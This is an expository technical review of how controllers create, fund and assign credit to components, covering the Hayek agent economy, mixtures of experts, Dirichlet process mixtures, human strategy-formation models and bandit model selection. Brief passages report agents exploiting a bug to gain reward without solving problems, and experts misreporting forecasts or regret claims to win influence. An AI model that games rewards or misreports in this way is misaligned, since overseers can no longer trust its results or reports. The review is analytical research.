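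An agent whose wealth exceeds ten times the standard starting capital creates a mutated copy of itself. It pays the child's starting capital out of its own wealth, then takes a tenth of the child's profits plus a small constant. Every agent pays a tax on the instructions it executes. If an agent's wealth falls below its starting capital, the system removes it and returns its remaining wealth to its creator.

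Hayek immediately removes a new agent that loses money on its first problem, even if the agent would have made a profit on average. It relies on creating many candidates rather than running the hundreds of trials needed to detect a small difference in performance. A successful agent's accumulated wealth protects it from later bad luck.

### Why cheating shouldn't pay

The argument for these rules starts with one agent's accounts. Suppose it buys the world for b, receives a reward r and sells to the next agent for b′. Before tax and its creator's share, its profit is

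r + b′ − b.

In each episode, the agents' combined profit equals the total reward minus the opening bid, which goes outside the system. Payments between agents cancel because each is one agent's cost and another's income, so agents can't get richer as a group by trading among themselves.

One example is a solution to Rush Hour, a puzzle in which players slide cars around a grid to free one of them. Agent 1052 bought the starting position for 6.749 and sold to agent 1011 for 7.369. Agent 1011 sold to agent 1006 for 9.208, which sold to agent 1198 for 13.741. Agent 1198 then outbid everyone again, paid itself, and finished the puzzle for a reward of 13. The first three agents gained 0.620, 1.839 and 4.533, while the last lost 0.741. Together they gained 6.251, which is the reward minus the opening bid.

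One agent can still profit from another's mistake, as agent 1006 did here. But an agent that keeps overpaying goes bankrupt, unless it makes enough money on other puzzles, as agent 1198 did. As bankrupt agents disappear, the price of a state should approach the reward that agents can obtain from it.

At that point the old ways to profit no longer work. An agent has to pay nearly the full reward to own the world just before the reward arrives. An agent whose action makes the state worse sells for less than it paid, and one that does nothing useful sells for about what it paid and loses money to the tax. A new agent can profit only by reaching a more valuable state than its competitors, or by reaching the same state more cheaply.

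Ownership matters as much as conserving money. An owner that estimates its position to be worth more than the offers can outbid the other agents at no cost, because it pays itself. Without that right, another agent could take over a promising position for less than it was worth, and the agent that did the earlier work would lose its reward.

The argument requires agents to accept only profitable trades, but Hayek's agents begin as random code. Baum and Durdanovic hoped that competition would bankrupt the irrational ones. To test the argument, they also deliberately broke the rules and checked whether the system failed as predicted.

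In one set of runs they chose the winner at random, with higher bidders more likely to win, as Wilson had done in a simple 1994 classifier system. These runs never solved problems with more than six blocks. Some randomness helps many controllers learn about untried components, but here it takes the world from the owners who value it most. When a tax removed money too quickly, the population fell back to essentially random agents.

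Creating money did just as much harm. More than once, a bug let agents obtain money without solving problems. The population quickly came to exploit the bug, and cooperation disappeared. Hayek's rules therefore protect against gaming only as long as the code that moves the money is correct and agents can't change it.

### What Hayek could solve

Most of the evidence comes from Blocks World, a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. The first stack is a template of n blocks. The learner moves one block at a time among the other three stacks to copy the template's colours in the second, then declares that it has finished. It receives a reward of n for a correct copy and nothing otherwise, so one error at the end of a long series of good moves can leave it with no reward.

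Baum's first machine learned to solve Blocks World problems of any size, but it needed extra rewards for partial progress during training, which Hayek3 did not. In its best run, after about a week of training on a 450 MHz computer, Hayek3 solved almost 90% of problems with 200-block templates and three colours. It solved 100-block problems virtually every time. Hundreds of agents acted in sequence, and some solutions required thousands of moves.

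The agents specialised without being told to. A few "cleaners" removed wrong blocks from the second stack, about a thousand "stackers" each tried a different way of adding correct ones, and "closers" declared the job finished. The agents still had trouble when the next block lay under five or ten others and none of them could reach it.

These results relied on a function that counted how many blocks at the bottom of the second stack were already correct. Without it, Hayek3 solved problems of about 50 blocks. When Baum and Durdanovic added an instruction that chose randomly between two pieces of code, the system consistently produced its own counting function. But this version was so slow that after a week the system could reliably solve only 20-block problems.

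The rival methods did much worse, though Baum and Durdanovic ran those tests too. A neural network solved problems with four blocks, or eight if it also had the counting function. Genetic programming, which evolves whole programs instead of rewarding separate parts, solved 70% of three-block problems and 30% of four-block ones. The comparison is good evidence that dividing credit helped on this task, but weaker evidence about other tasks. On Rubik's cube, Hayek made progress for a few days and then stalled with about half of a scrambled cube solved.

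They also tried agents whose only job was to create or modify other agents. A creator earned a share of its descendants' profits, and the system removed it if its wealth and theirs together fell below the starting capital. After a week, these runs performed 30% to 50% better than a control in which the system discarded each new agent and made a random mutation instead, so some creators had learned something useful. However, as with EURISKO, improving the process that made components took a lot of computation. Matching and rewriting code was so slow that the system did no better overall than the simpler one.

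The auction has also influenced later designs. *Economy of Minds* replaces Hayek's programs with prompted language models. In *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025) note the auction's similarity to boundedly rational inductive agents, in which the highest-bidding trader makes a decision. They also identify a limit of the original auction, in which one agent buys the whole world and so has to estimate the value of everything in it, even if it changes only a small part. They propose dividing the world into goods that different agents can own at the same time.

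### The 2001 reimplementation

Baum and Durdanovic reported that Hayek's behaviour was largely robust to changes in its settings. But when Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber rebuilt Hayek4, a later version whose agents are rewriting rules, they found it hard to reproduce. They had to tune several settings, and keeping the economy stable seemed "to remain an art".

In their version, agents could have children once their wealth passed 1000. A parent gave each child some starting money and took a share of its later profits. Children's rules were random, copied or mutated. The system removed agents that had been inactive for about 100 problems, so an agent could fail either by losing money or by never winning an auction.

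Kwee and colleagues first installed the five agents that Baum and Durdanovic had reported as a solution for Blocks World problems of any size. The agents reached stacks of 20 blocks within 800 problems and 30 within 1000, which confirmed that the solution exists and that the auction can run it.

They then allowed the agents to have children, with mutation still turned off, and progress became much slower. They thought the children were probably disrupting the solution, because the bidding scheme let new agents win every auction. Baum and Durdanovic had seen a milder form of this in Hayek3, where new agents often caused failures and performance improved whenever they paused the creation of agents. A new agent can be tested only by taking work from an agent that already does it well.

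Starting from scratch, the reimplementation never found the five-agent solution. It usually reached stacks of five blocks and then stopped improving. Kwee and colleagues suspected that instability grew with the size of the task, but they had also made changes that might matter, allowing only one rule per agent, updating bids by a different method, and paying a fixed reward of 100 instead of one that grew with the stack. The failure shows that the published rules weren't enough to reproduce the original result easily, but because of these changes it doesn't refute that result.

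The system did better on a small maze that required memory. Two positions looked identical but called for opposite moves, so no agent could choose correctly from what it saw. Kwee and colleagues added one bit of memory that agents could read and write. After about 1000 problems, the agents had learned to set the bit according to their starting side and to use it at the ambiguous positions. The population had grown to 1000 or more before shrinking to eight.

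By then all eight agents bid 100, the full reward, so each paid about as much as it received. Their wealth still ranged from about 103 to 951, so none had the 1000 required to create a child. One of the poorest made the final move to the food in every published solution, while the richest acted in only some of them. Once bids had settled, wealth mostly reflected profits from earlier in training and was a poor guide to which agents the system needed.

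## 1987–2021: Adding a component when the existing ones explain the data badly

XCS creates a rule when none of its existing rules matches the situation. Neural-network researchers, statisticians and psychologists have used a broader form of this idea, adding a component when every existing one fits the data poorly. Hayek's auction needed prices and rewards, but this method needs only a measure of fit. The controller must still have a threshold for how poor the fit has to be before it adds a component, and most of the failures come from how that threshold is set.

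### The vigilance threshold

A network that sorts patterns into categories has to learn new categories without constantly rewriting the old ones in response to irrelevant events. To do this, Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, use one subsystem to store familiar categories and a second to reset the first when an unfamiliar pattern arrives.

An incoming pattern activates the category that looks closest. The network then compares the pattern with that category's prototype, the set of features it has learned. If they differ too much, the network switches the category off while the pattern is present and tries another. If no category matches closely enough, the network creates a new one. Once learning has settled, familiar patterns activate their category without any search, so recognition doesn't slow down as categories accumulate.

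A single number called vigilance determines how much mismatch is too much. In the version for binary patterns that Carpenter and Grossberg published in 1987, a category passes if

(features shared by pattern and prototype) / (features in the pattern) ≥ ρ,

where ρ is the vigilance, between 0 and 1. Suppose two patterns have three features each and differ in one of them. The match is 2/3, or about 0.67. If the patterns have 31 features each and differ in the same one, the match is 30/31, or about 0.97. With a vigilance of 0.9, the network puts the first pair in separate categories and the second pair in the same one. In the second case it also deletes the mismatched feature from the prototype, because it treats the difference as noise.

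When the network puts a pattern in the wrong category and receives negative reinforcement, vigilance can rise, which makes the network learn finer categories. But the whole network shares one vigilance value, so an error on one kind of pattern also makes the network stricter about all the others while vigilance stays high.

The best setting depends on whether it is worse, for the task at hand, to reject a pattern that belongs or to accept one that doesn't. Carpenter and Grossberg quote the psychologist Michael Posner, who found that people taught a narrow concept tend to reject slightly distorted examples of it, while people taught a variable concept often accept patterns that don't belong.

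### Experts that compete for examples

In 1991, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, trained several small neural networks, called experts, together with a gating network that decides how much each expert counts for each example. The gating network gives expert j a score x(j) and turns the scores into proportions:

p(j) = exp(x(j)) / [exp(x(1)) + … + exp(x(m))],

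where m is the number of experts. The proportions are all positive and add up to 1.

Some earlier systems compared the desired output with a blend of all the experts' outputs. Each expert then learned to correct whatever error the others had left, so a change in one expert changed the task of all the rest, and many experts ended up working on every example. Jacobs and colleagues made each expert produce the whole answer instead. How much an expert learns from an example depends on its responsibility,

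h(i) = p(i) × exp(−e(i)²/2) / [sum of p(j) × exp(−e(j)²/2) over all experts],

where e(i) is the distance between expert i's output and the desired one.

Suppose two experts have equal proportions and errors of 1 and 2. Their responsibilities are about 82% and 18%. The size of each correction is the responsibility times the error, so the better expert's correction is 0.82, more than twice the worse expert's 0.36. If the corrections were weighted by the gate's proportions alone, the worse expert's correction would be twice the better expert's.

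Jacobs and colleagues tested the method on recordings of four vowels by 75 speakers, training on 50 speakers and testing on the other 25. Each expert could draw only one straight boundary between vowels. Mixtures of four or eight experts needed about 1,100 passes through the training data, while ordinary networks with roughly as many parameters needed 2,200 to 2,400. But every system classified 90% of the test cases correctly.

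In every run, all but two or three experts ended with proportions close to zero on every example. This did no harm here, because two or three straight boundaries were enough to separate the four vowels. In effect, the system set its number of components by dropping the ones it didn't need, but it could not exceed the four or eight it started with.

Chance early in training helped determine which experts stayed in use. The gate at first weighted all the experts equally, and they all moved towards the same average solution. Then one expert happened to receive more error from one pair of vowels than from the other and began to specialise in that pair. Its responsibility for those vowels rose, so it learned more from them and improved further on them.

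### A prior weight for something new

Statisticians often handle an unknown number of components with a Dirichlet process mixture, a model that allows infinitely many components but uses only some of them for any finite set of data. The part that governs new components is called the Chinese restaurant process, after a story about customers who either join an occupied table or start a new one. After n data points, the next point belongs

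- to existing component k with probability n(k)/(n + α), where n(k) is the number of points it already has;
- to a new component with probability α/(n + α).

The concentration parameter α is positive, and a larger α favours more components. These prior probabilities do not depend on the new point's value. The model then multiplies each one by the likelihood of that value under the corresponding component, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

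For example, let α = 1, and suppose that one component with a known mean of 0 has six points and another with a known mean of 5 has three. Every component has a standard deviation of 1. The prior weights for the next point are 0.6 for the first component, 0.3 for the second and 0.1 for a new one. The new component's mean is unknown, with a prior standard deviation of 10 around 0, so a point from it has a predictive variance of 10² + 1² = 101.

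If the next point is at 7, its probability density is 0.0540 under the component at 5, 0.0311 under a new component, and almost zero under the component at 0. For the first two, the weighted values are 0.3 × 0.0540 = 0.0162 and 0.1 × 0.0311 = 0.0031, so the probability that the point belongs to a new component is 0.0031/0.0193, or about 16%.

| Position of the new point | Probability of the component at 5 | Probability of a new component |
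|---|---|---|
| 7 | 83.9% | 16.1% |
| 8 | 31.5% | 68.5% |
| 9 | 1.5% | 98.5% |

The result depends heavily on two settings that the designer chooses. With α = 0.1 instead of 1, the probability that the point at 8 needs a new component falls from 68.5% to 18%. With a prior standard deviation of 100 instead of 10, it falls to 23%. The wider prior has this effect because it spreads a new component's possible locations over a larger range, which lowers the probability of a point at any particular place. An existing component can then be the more probable source of the point even if it predicts the point only moderately well.

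A point also has to be farther from a large component than from a small one before a new component becomes the more likely explanation. With three points in the component at 5, a point above it has to be about 2.7 standard deviations away. With 300 points there, it has to be about 4.1 standard deviations away. This helps prevent false alarms, because a large component will produce some distant points by chance, but it also makes a small group near a large one harder to discover.

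### How people decide to form a new strategy

Collins and Koechlin (2012), in *Reasoning, Learning, and Creativity*, propose that people form a new strategy when they judge none of their current ones reliable. Their PROBE model tracks a few strategies and estimates the probability that each fits the present situation, allowing that none may fit. A strategy is reliable if it is more likely to fit than not. At most one can therefore be reliable at a time, and that one controls behaviour.

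If none is reliable, PROBE creates a provisional strategy by mixing older ones from long-term memory. The new strategy starts out unreliable but learns from its results. If it becomes reliable before any of the others do, the model keeps it. If an older strategy becomes reliable first, the model discards the new one and uses the older one.

In the first experiment, 22 people saw one of three digits on each trial and pressed one of four buttons. The correct button was rewarded 90% of the time and each wrong one 10%. Every 36 to 54 trials, the correct buttons changed without warning. In one session every change brought a new set of correct buttons, while in the other the same three sets kept returning.

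A simplified calculation shows why one failure shouldn't trigger a new strategy in this task. The answers change on about 3% of trials. If a person was sure of the old strategy before a trial and then sees it fail, the probability of a change is

0.03 × 0.9 / (0.03 × 0.9 + 0.97 × 0.1) ≈ 22%.

A second consecutive failure raises it above 70%. The participants behaved roughly this way. Their exploratory responses peaked at about 40% three or four trials after a change, and after about 30 trials they answered correctly about 90% of the time.

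Participants also adapted faster when an old set of answers returned than when they met a new one. Collins and Koechlin compared PROBE with a model that made every new strategy permanent immediately, a model that never created strategies, and a basic learning model with a single strategy. When the models were fitted to the participants' choices, only PROBE reproduced the difference between the sessions. Participants answered correctly on 77% of trials, close to the 80% PROBE could reach with the best settings.

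In a second experiment, with 49 people, the colour of the digits was a clue to which set of answers applied. Participants adapted about as quickly to a familiar set in new colours as in its usual colours, and faster than to a new set. They had therefore stored the answers as a reusable strategy, separately from the colours.

About a third of the participants in each experiment could not recall the recurring sets afterwards, and they adapted no faster to old sets than to new ones. The main change needed to fit PROBE to their behaviour was more initial confidence in new strategies. They seem to have accepted new strategies too soon and relearned what they already knew. This readiness to create strategies helped in the second experiment, however, where they adapted faster than the other participants when the answers were new.

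People could monitor only a few strategies. PROBE fitted best when it tracked three or four, and that number barely changed when another 30 people faced four recurring sets instead of three. These 30 did no better than if every set had been new.

Donoso, Collins and Koechlin (2014), in *Foundations of human reasoning in the prefrontal cortex*, looked for the same process in the brain. They scanned 40 people, aged 18 to 26 according to Inserm's *How does the brain adapt to different situations?* (2014), during a task inspired by the code-breaking game Mastermind. They found that one set of regions in the front of the brain tracked the reliability of the current strategy, while another tracked two or three alternatives.

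Nobody can see a person create a strategy. Koechlin told Medical Xpress' *Upfront and personal* (2014) that the decisions to create, confirm or reject one occurred only about 30 times in each person's 1,500 trials, and the researchers relied on their model to predict when. The scans therefore support the model if those predictions are right, but another model that placed these decisions at similar times might match the same brain activity.

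### New memories for movement

People also seem to add components when they learn movements. *Contextual inference underlies the learning of sensorimotor repertoires* (Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert, 2021) presents the COIN model, which keeps a separate memory for each context, such as lifting a heavy cup or a light one. After each movement, the model estimates the probability that each known context, or a new one, caused what happened. It creates a new memory with the same probability that it assigns to a new context.

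The experiments used a robotic handle that pushed the hand sideways as people reached for a target. Sixteen people practised for 125 trials against a push in one direction, then for 15 against a push in the opposite direction. In the next 150 trials, the robot held the hand on a straight path and measured how hard the person pushed against it. Half of the participants also had two trials with the original push early in this phase.

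Those two trials brought back much of the original adaptation, which lasted until the end of the experiment. COIN predicted this because it treats the two trials as strong evidence that the first context has returned. The standard alternative, which has one fast and one slow learning process but no contexts, predicted only a brief recovery. COIN fitted the data better for six of the eight people in each group. The groups were small, but the long recovery is hard to explain with a model whose learning decays.

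The remaining 24 participants learned two contexts, each with its own target and direction of push. Heald and colleagues then mixed these clues, for instance by showing the target of one context with the push of the other. People updated their memory of the first context most when both clues pointed to it, least when both pointed to the second, and by an amount in between when the clues conflicted. COIN updates every memory in proportion to its responsibility, as a mixture of experts does, whereas PROBE updates only the strategy in control. The two models describe different tasks, so both could be right.

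*Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* describes a model that, like COIN, has several processes learning in parallel and allows changes that don't show immediately in behaviour. Such changes alone therefore don't prove that people create a separate memory for each context.

### Noise, order and slow change

Any rule of this kind can mistake noise for something new. PROBE reduces the damage by making each new strategy provisional. The controller can create a strategy on weak evidence, as long as it discards it if an older one turns out to fit. The older strategy must still be available for comparison, which is one reason not to replace a component as soon as its successor appears.

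The order of the data can also change how many components a controller creates. A simple controller might create a component when a point is more than 3.5 away from every existing component, and otherwise move the nearest component halfway to the point. If the points arrive in the order 0, 2, 4, the first component moves from 0 to 1, which is only 3 away from the point at 4, so the controller creates no second component. If they arrive in the order 0, 4, 2, the point at 4 is too far from the component at 0, so the controller creates a second one.

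A full Dirichlet process calculation avoids this, because the prior probability of a grouping depends only on the sizes of the groups. But it requires re-evaluating every earlier decision whenever a point arrives. Koechlin pointed out that the computing time and memory this takes grow exponentially, so PROBE doesn't revise old decisions. Most practical controllers don't either, since they can't reassign past tasks to a different agent.

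Slow change causes the opposite error to noise. If the same simple controller sees points at 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, its component follows them, and the gap never exceeds 2. The component can move from 0 to 100 without the controller creating another. By then no component fits data near 0, although one used to. If the data had jumped suddenly from 0 to 4, the controller would have created a new component and left the old one unchanged.

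COIN behaves similarly. When the robot introduces a push gradually, the model changes an existing memory instead of creating a new one. Heald and colleagues use this to explain why people take longer to return to normal after a gradual push than after a sudden one, when they can go back to an older memory that hasn't changed. A meta-controller could catch such a gradual shift by comparing new data with a saved copy of each component as well as the current version. The difference from the saved copy keeps growing even if the current version adapts to the data.

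### Too many components, even with unlimited data

Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, prove that more data doesn't always correct a bad guess about the number of components, though it usually helps. They fit a Dirichlet process mixture with α = 1 to data from a single normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mixture's components have exactly the right shape, but as the number of points grows, the probability the model gives to there being only one component goes to 0.

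The prior explains this. With α = 1, the correct grouping, which keeps all n points together, has a prior probability of 1/n. A grouping that separates one particular point from the rest has a prior probability of 1/(n(n − 1)). There are n such groupings, so together they have a prior probability of 1/(n − 1), slightly more than the correct one.

The data count against the split much less than they should. When n is large and the average of the points is close to 0, splitting off one point multiplies the fit by at least about 0.7. The odds of two components against one therefore stay above roughly 0.7, however much data arrives, and the probability of one component can't settle above about 59%. Miller and Harrison use a more cautious count that gives a limit of 74%, which is enough to show that the probability never approaches 100%.

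To show that the probability of the correct answer falls all the way to 0, the proof adds the groupings that split off two points, three points and so on. If splitting off one point contributes 1, these contribute at least about 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The sum grows without limit, and so do the odds against the correct answer. But the sum grows only logarithmically, so the proof doesn't show that the error is serious at ordinary sample sizes.

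The proof works for any fixed α. In another 2013 paper, *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, Miller and Harrison show that the posterior does not concentrate on the true number of components for a wider class of models and many component shapes. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) notes that nobody knows how fast the problem develops, and that the choice of α may matter more for a finite data set.

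How much the extra components matter also depends on what the model is used for. They do little harm if a statistician only wants the overall distribution of the data, which the same model can estimate very well because a superfluous component may have almost no weight. They matter more to a meta-controller that builds an agent for each component, because it has to do all the work of creating an agent even if that agent gets only one task in a thousand.

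Researchers have tried ignoring the tiny components, which often helps. But Miller and Harrison object that this abandons the model without specifying a replacement. They prefer to put a prior directly on the number of components, which gives the right number with enough data under very general conditions. They found the computation nearly identical to that for a Dirichlet process mixture, but *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) describes the computation as notoriously harder, for example when there are many components.

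Another repair keeps the Dirichlet process but estimates α from the data. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, give α a prior distribution, as most users of these models already do. The prior can be as simple as a uniform distribution between 0 and some upper limit. If thousands of points have needed only a few components, the estimate of α is small, which makes new components less likely. Between the 1,000th and the 2,000th point, the Chinese restaurant process adds an average of about 0.7 components with α = 1, but only 0.07 with α = 0.1. As the data accumulate, the estimate of α shrinks towards 0 fast enough to cancel the effect that Miller and Harrison found.

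Ascolani and colleagues prove this for components that cover a limited range and don't overlap. With a fixed α, the model still fails on the same data. For normal components, whose range is unlimited, they prove it only when every data point has the same value. Their theorems therefore don't cover Miller and Harrison's original example, but they do show that the fixed α causes the failure in other cases. The equivalent in a meta-controller would be to make the threshold for creating a sub-agent depend on how often earlier additions proved necessary.

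### Keeping every expert busy

Large language models now use mixtures of experts for a different purpose, which is to have far more parameters than they use for any one token. Each layer has many experts, but each token passes through only a few of them. The tendency to abandon experts did no harm with four vowels, but here it wastes most of the model's parameters. It also slows computation, because the experts sit on different chips and the busiest chip delays the rest.

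Shazeer and colleagues reported in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) that this collapse reinforces itself, because the favoured experts get more training. Controllers that learn to delegate to language-model agents can collapse in a similar way.

The usual remedy is a penalty for unequal use. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, in *Switch Transformers* (2021), add a term to the training objective that is proportional to

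N × [f(1)P(1) + f(2)P(2) + … + f(N)P(N)],

where N is the number of experts, f(i) the share of tokens that expert i receives and P(i) the average probability that the gate gives it. With four equally used experts, the expression equals 1. If one expert has 70% of the tokens and of the probability, and the others have 10% each, it is 2.08. If one expert has everything, it is 4.

This penalty measures how much each expert is used, and equal use may not be best. Suppose 80% of the tokens are prose and 20% are computer code, and a layer has two experts. One expert could specialise in prose and the other in code, but equal use would force the code expert to take prose tokens amounting to 30% of the total, which would make up 60% of its work. A stronger penalty prevents collapse more reliably but also pushes the experts further towards doing the same job.

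The penalty's effect depends on how many tokens it covers at once. Requiring equal use within each document spreads even an all-code document across all the experts, while requiring it only across a large batch of documents lets a code expert process most of one document and little of the next. For this reason, Alibaba's Qwen3 models, released in 2025, balance use over the whole batch. They have 128 experts per layer, with eight active for each token.

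DeepSeek's V3 model, released at the end of 2024, balances the load across its experts mainly by adding an adjustable bias to each expert's score when the router chooses experts. After each training step, the bias goes down for overloaded experts and up for underused ones. The bias affects only which experts the router chooses, while the original scores still determine how much each chosen expert counts. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

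DeepSeek's tests suggest that the scope of the balancing matters more than the method. In a model with about a billion parameters, the prediction error on new text was 2.258 with a penalty applied to each text separately, and 2.253 with either the adjustable bias or a penalty applied to the whole batch. The experts also specialised more by subject with the bias than with the penalty on each text. The difference in error is small and DeepSeek was testing its own design, but a model with about three billion parameters showed the same pattern.

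None of these methods checks whether an expert contributes anything the others don't. Two identical experts that each take half the tokens are perfectly balanced, even though removing one would remove only capacity the model wasn't using.

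## 2017–2023: What can be proved when the components learn or misreport

Balancing the load keeps experts in use, but it doesn't guarantee good results. Prediction with expert advice, a branch of learning theory, does offer a guarantee. A controller repeatedly predicts an event, such as whether it will rain, with the help of several experts, which may be people or programs. When the outcome arrives, each expert incurs a loss between 0 and 1, and the controller multiplies that expert's weight by

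1 − η × loss,

where the learning rate η is a small positive number. Suppose η = 0.1 and two experts start with equal weights. If one loses 0.2 in every round and the other 0.5, the first holds 83% of the total weight after 50 rounds.

Regret is the controller's total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert, picked with hindsight. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, restate the classical guarantee from the 1990s. If the controller chooses at random in proportion to the weights, its expected loss is at most

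(1 + η) × m + (ln n)/η,

where n is the number of experts and m is the total loss of the best one. With ten experts, 10,000 rounds and a well-chosen η, this limits the regret to about 300, or 0.03 per round. With a thousand experts the limit rises only to about 525, so adding experts costs little. The guarantee holds even if an opponent picks the outcomes.

It assumes, however, that an expert's forecasts are equally good whether or not the controller follows them, and that experts report what they believe.

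### Components that need practice

A component that learns from its own tasks violates the first assumption. Suppose component A always earns 0.6 per task, while component B earns 0.4 on each of its first 100 tasks and 0.9 on every task after that. Over 10,000 rounds, A alone earns 6,000 and B alone earns 100 × 0.4 + 9,900 × 0.9 = 8,950, so a controller that abandons B early loses about 2,950. B earns only 20 less than A would over the first 100 tasks, and it makes up that difference in its next 67.

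Occasional random trials may come too late. If the controller tries B in 1% of rounds, B takes about 10,000 rounds to finish practising. At 5%, B takes about 2,000 rounds, and a controller that compares lifetime averages needs roughly 1,300 more before B's average overtakes A's.

*Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (Agarwal, Luo and colleagues, 2016) studies controllers for components of this kind. A bandit algorithm gets feedback only on the actions it takes. A standard bandit algorithm can also serve as the controller, with each component as one of its actions, but its guarantee then uses the wrong comparison. It compares the controller with the 0.4 that B would have earned in each round, given how little practice B had. By that measure, a controller that dropped B on the first day has no regret. The paper instead compares the controller with what B would have earned if B had handled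 every round.

They first prove that no controller can keep this kind of regret low for all possible components. Their counterexample has four actions with fixed losses. In one case, actions 1 and 2 have losses of 0.1 and 0.2, in an unknown order, while actions 3 and 4 have losses of 0.3 and 0.4. In the other case, the two pairs swap losses. One component chooses between actions 1 and 2. It tries action 1 in the first round, and the loss shows which of the two is better. The other component does the same with actions 3 and 4, trying action 3 first. If the controller doesn't follow a component in the first round, that component misses its only chance to learn and chooses at random between its two actions from then on. The controller has no information about which component to follow first, and the wrong choice adds an avoidable loss of 0.05 per round on average, or 500 over 10,000 rounds.

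These components are unusually brittle, so Agarwal and colleagues limit their guarantee to stable ones. To make up for missing feedback, the controller divides each loss it observes by the probability with which it chose that component, and it sends the other components a loss of 0. If it uses a component 5% of the time, a constant loss of 0.4 reaches that component as 8 in about one round in 20 and as 0 in the rest. The average is still correct, but the component has to learn from losses that vary much more.

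A component counts as stable if its regret grows no faster than the largest of these multipliers. If the controller's probability of using a stable component drops to 1%, the component's regret may be up to 100 times as large. For several common algorithms, regret grows only with the square root of the multiplier, so it would be up to ten times as large. Agarwal and colleagues show that most existing bandit algorithms meet the condition, some after simple changes.

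Their controller, CORRAL, is slow to take work away from a losing component. In EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, the probability of using a component shrinks exponentially as its losses accumulate, whereas in CORRAL's basic update, 1 divided by the probability grows only linearly. Suppose both controllers start out using A and B equally often, with η = 0.1. Ignoring chance fluctuations, EXP3 would give B only about 35 tasks, however long the run lasted. After 500 rounds, EXP3's odds against using B would be about 22,000 to 1, while CORRAL's update would still use B in 9% of rounds. Under CORRAL, B would by then have had about 100 tasks and would be starting to earn 0.9.

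CORRAL also raises a component's learning rate whenever the probability of choosing that component falls below a new threshold, by about 11% each time in a run of 10,000 rounds. If the component later improves, its share of the work can recover faster.

For M stable components and T rounds, CORRAL's regret is at most of the order of

√(M × T) + M × R,

apart from logarithmic factors, where R is the regret that the chosen component would have on its own. Doubling the number of components doubles the second term, so a large pool costs much more here than it does when the controller can see every expert's forecast. The designer also has to set the learning rate from R, which is usually unknown.

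A single learning rate can't suit components with very different values of R. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' examples, a component's own regret grows as T^(2/3), but its guarantee under CORRAL is only T^(3/4) because they set the learning rate to suit a faster learner. Ignoring constants, those regret bounds are about 460 and 1,000 over 10,000 rounds.

### Keeping the regrets level

Abbasi-Yadkori, Pacchiano and Phan (2020) propose a simpler rule in *Regret Balancing for Bandit and RL Model Selection*. The controller estimates how much reward it has lost so far by using each component, then uses the one with the smallest loss. A component can have a small loss because it performs well or because it has had few tasks, so the rule gives work to both kinds.

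To estimate these losses, the controller needs to know how much it could have earned. It calculates

average reward so far + U/(number of uses)

for each component and takes the highest result as its estimate of the best possible average. U is an upper limit on the best component's regret, and the designer has to supply it.

In the example, B scores 0.5 below a steady 0.9 on each of its first 100 tasks, so its regret is 50. If U is 50 for both components, the rule amounts to using whichever has the higher result. A's result after N uses is 0.6 + 50/N, which drops below 0.9 at the 167th use, while B's never does. The controller therefore uses A at most 167 times and then stays with B. It loses 50 by using A and another 50 while B learns. The total of 100 equals the theorem's limit, M × U.

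This result can fail if U is set wrongly. With U = 10, B gets fewer than 50 tasks and never finishes practising, so the controller loses nearly 3,000. With U = 500, the controller gives A about 1,400 tasks, losing about 425 on them compared with B at its best.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that, in some problems, a controller does worse than its best component unless it knows that component's regret or can try the actions directly. Their proofs use a component that performs badly until the controller gives up on it, but would have acted perfectly if the controller had used it a little longer. The controller cannot use the record to distinguish this component from one that would never improve. In their tests, when they used the rule to choose between two bandit algorithms, it did better than the worse one but not as well as the better one.

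*Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues, 2020) removes the need for a single correct limit. Each component has its own claimed regret bound, and only one of these bounds has to be true. The controller assigns tasks so that the claimed bounds stay equal. If one component's claimed bound is 10√n after n uses and another's is 20√n, the first gets four times as many tasks.

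The controller also checks the claims against results. For each component, it adds the claimed regret per use and a margin for chance to the average reward. If the total is below another component's average minus that other component's margin, the claim must be false, and the controller eliminates the component that made it. Suppose B had claimed a regret of at most 50 but never improved. Without the margins, the controller would eliminate B once 0.4 + 50/n fell below 0.6, after 250 uses. By then, B's total reward would be 250 × 0.2 = 50 lower than A's would have been over the same number of uses, which equals the regret B claimed.

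The controller therefore chooses a component with a low claim more often, but eliminates it after a smaller shortfall. With high probability, the controller never eliminates a component whose claim is true. If the best true claim is d√n and F of the M claims are false, the controller's regret is at most about (M + d√F) times that claim, ignoring constants and logarithms. With five components, four false claims and d = 3, this factor is 11. If the false claims are far from the truth, the factor falls to about M in long runs. *Best of Both Worlds Model Selection* (2022) extends regret balancing to rewards that an opponent can choose.

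These proofs treat the claims as given. A component that could pick its own claim might pick whatever brought it the most work.

### Forecasts that win influence

Experts may also be tempted to misreport their forecasts. Suppose an expert believes that the chance of rain is 0.7, and the controller uses absolute loss, the distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain). The expected loss is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for an honest forecast, but 0.30 for a forecast of 1. Under squared loss, an honest forecast has the lowest expected loss, 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while a forecast of 1 still has 0.30.

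Under absolute loss, a controller that keeps copying the forecasters with the most weight will favour those that round every forecast to 0 or 1. As with EURISKO's H59, this can happen without any forecaster intending it.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that when each expert maximises its expected weight, honesty is always a best strategy if and only if the weight update is a proper scoring rule, meaning that no forecast has a better expected score than the expert's true belief. The result also covers groups of experts that coordinate their forecasts to raise their total weight, which is unusual because collusion defeats many similar guarantees, for example in auctions. Multiplying weights by 1 − η × squared loss is a proper scoring rule, so the standard method already works for an owner who cares about squared loss.

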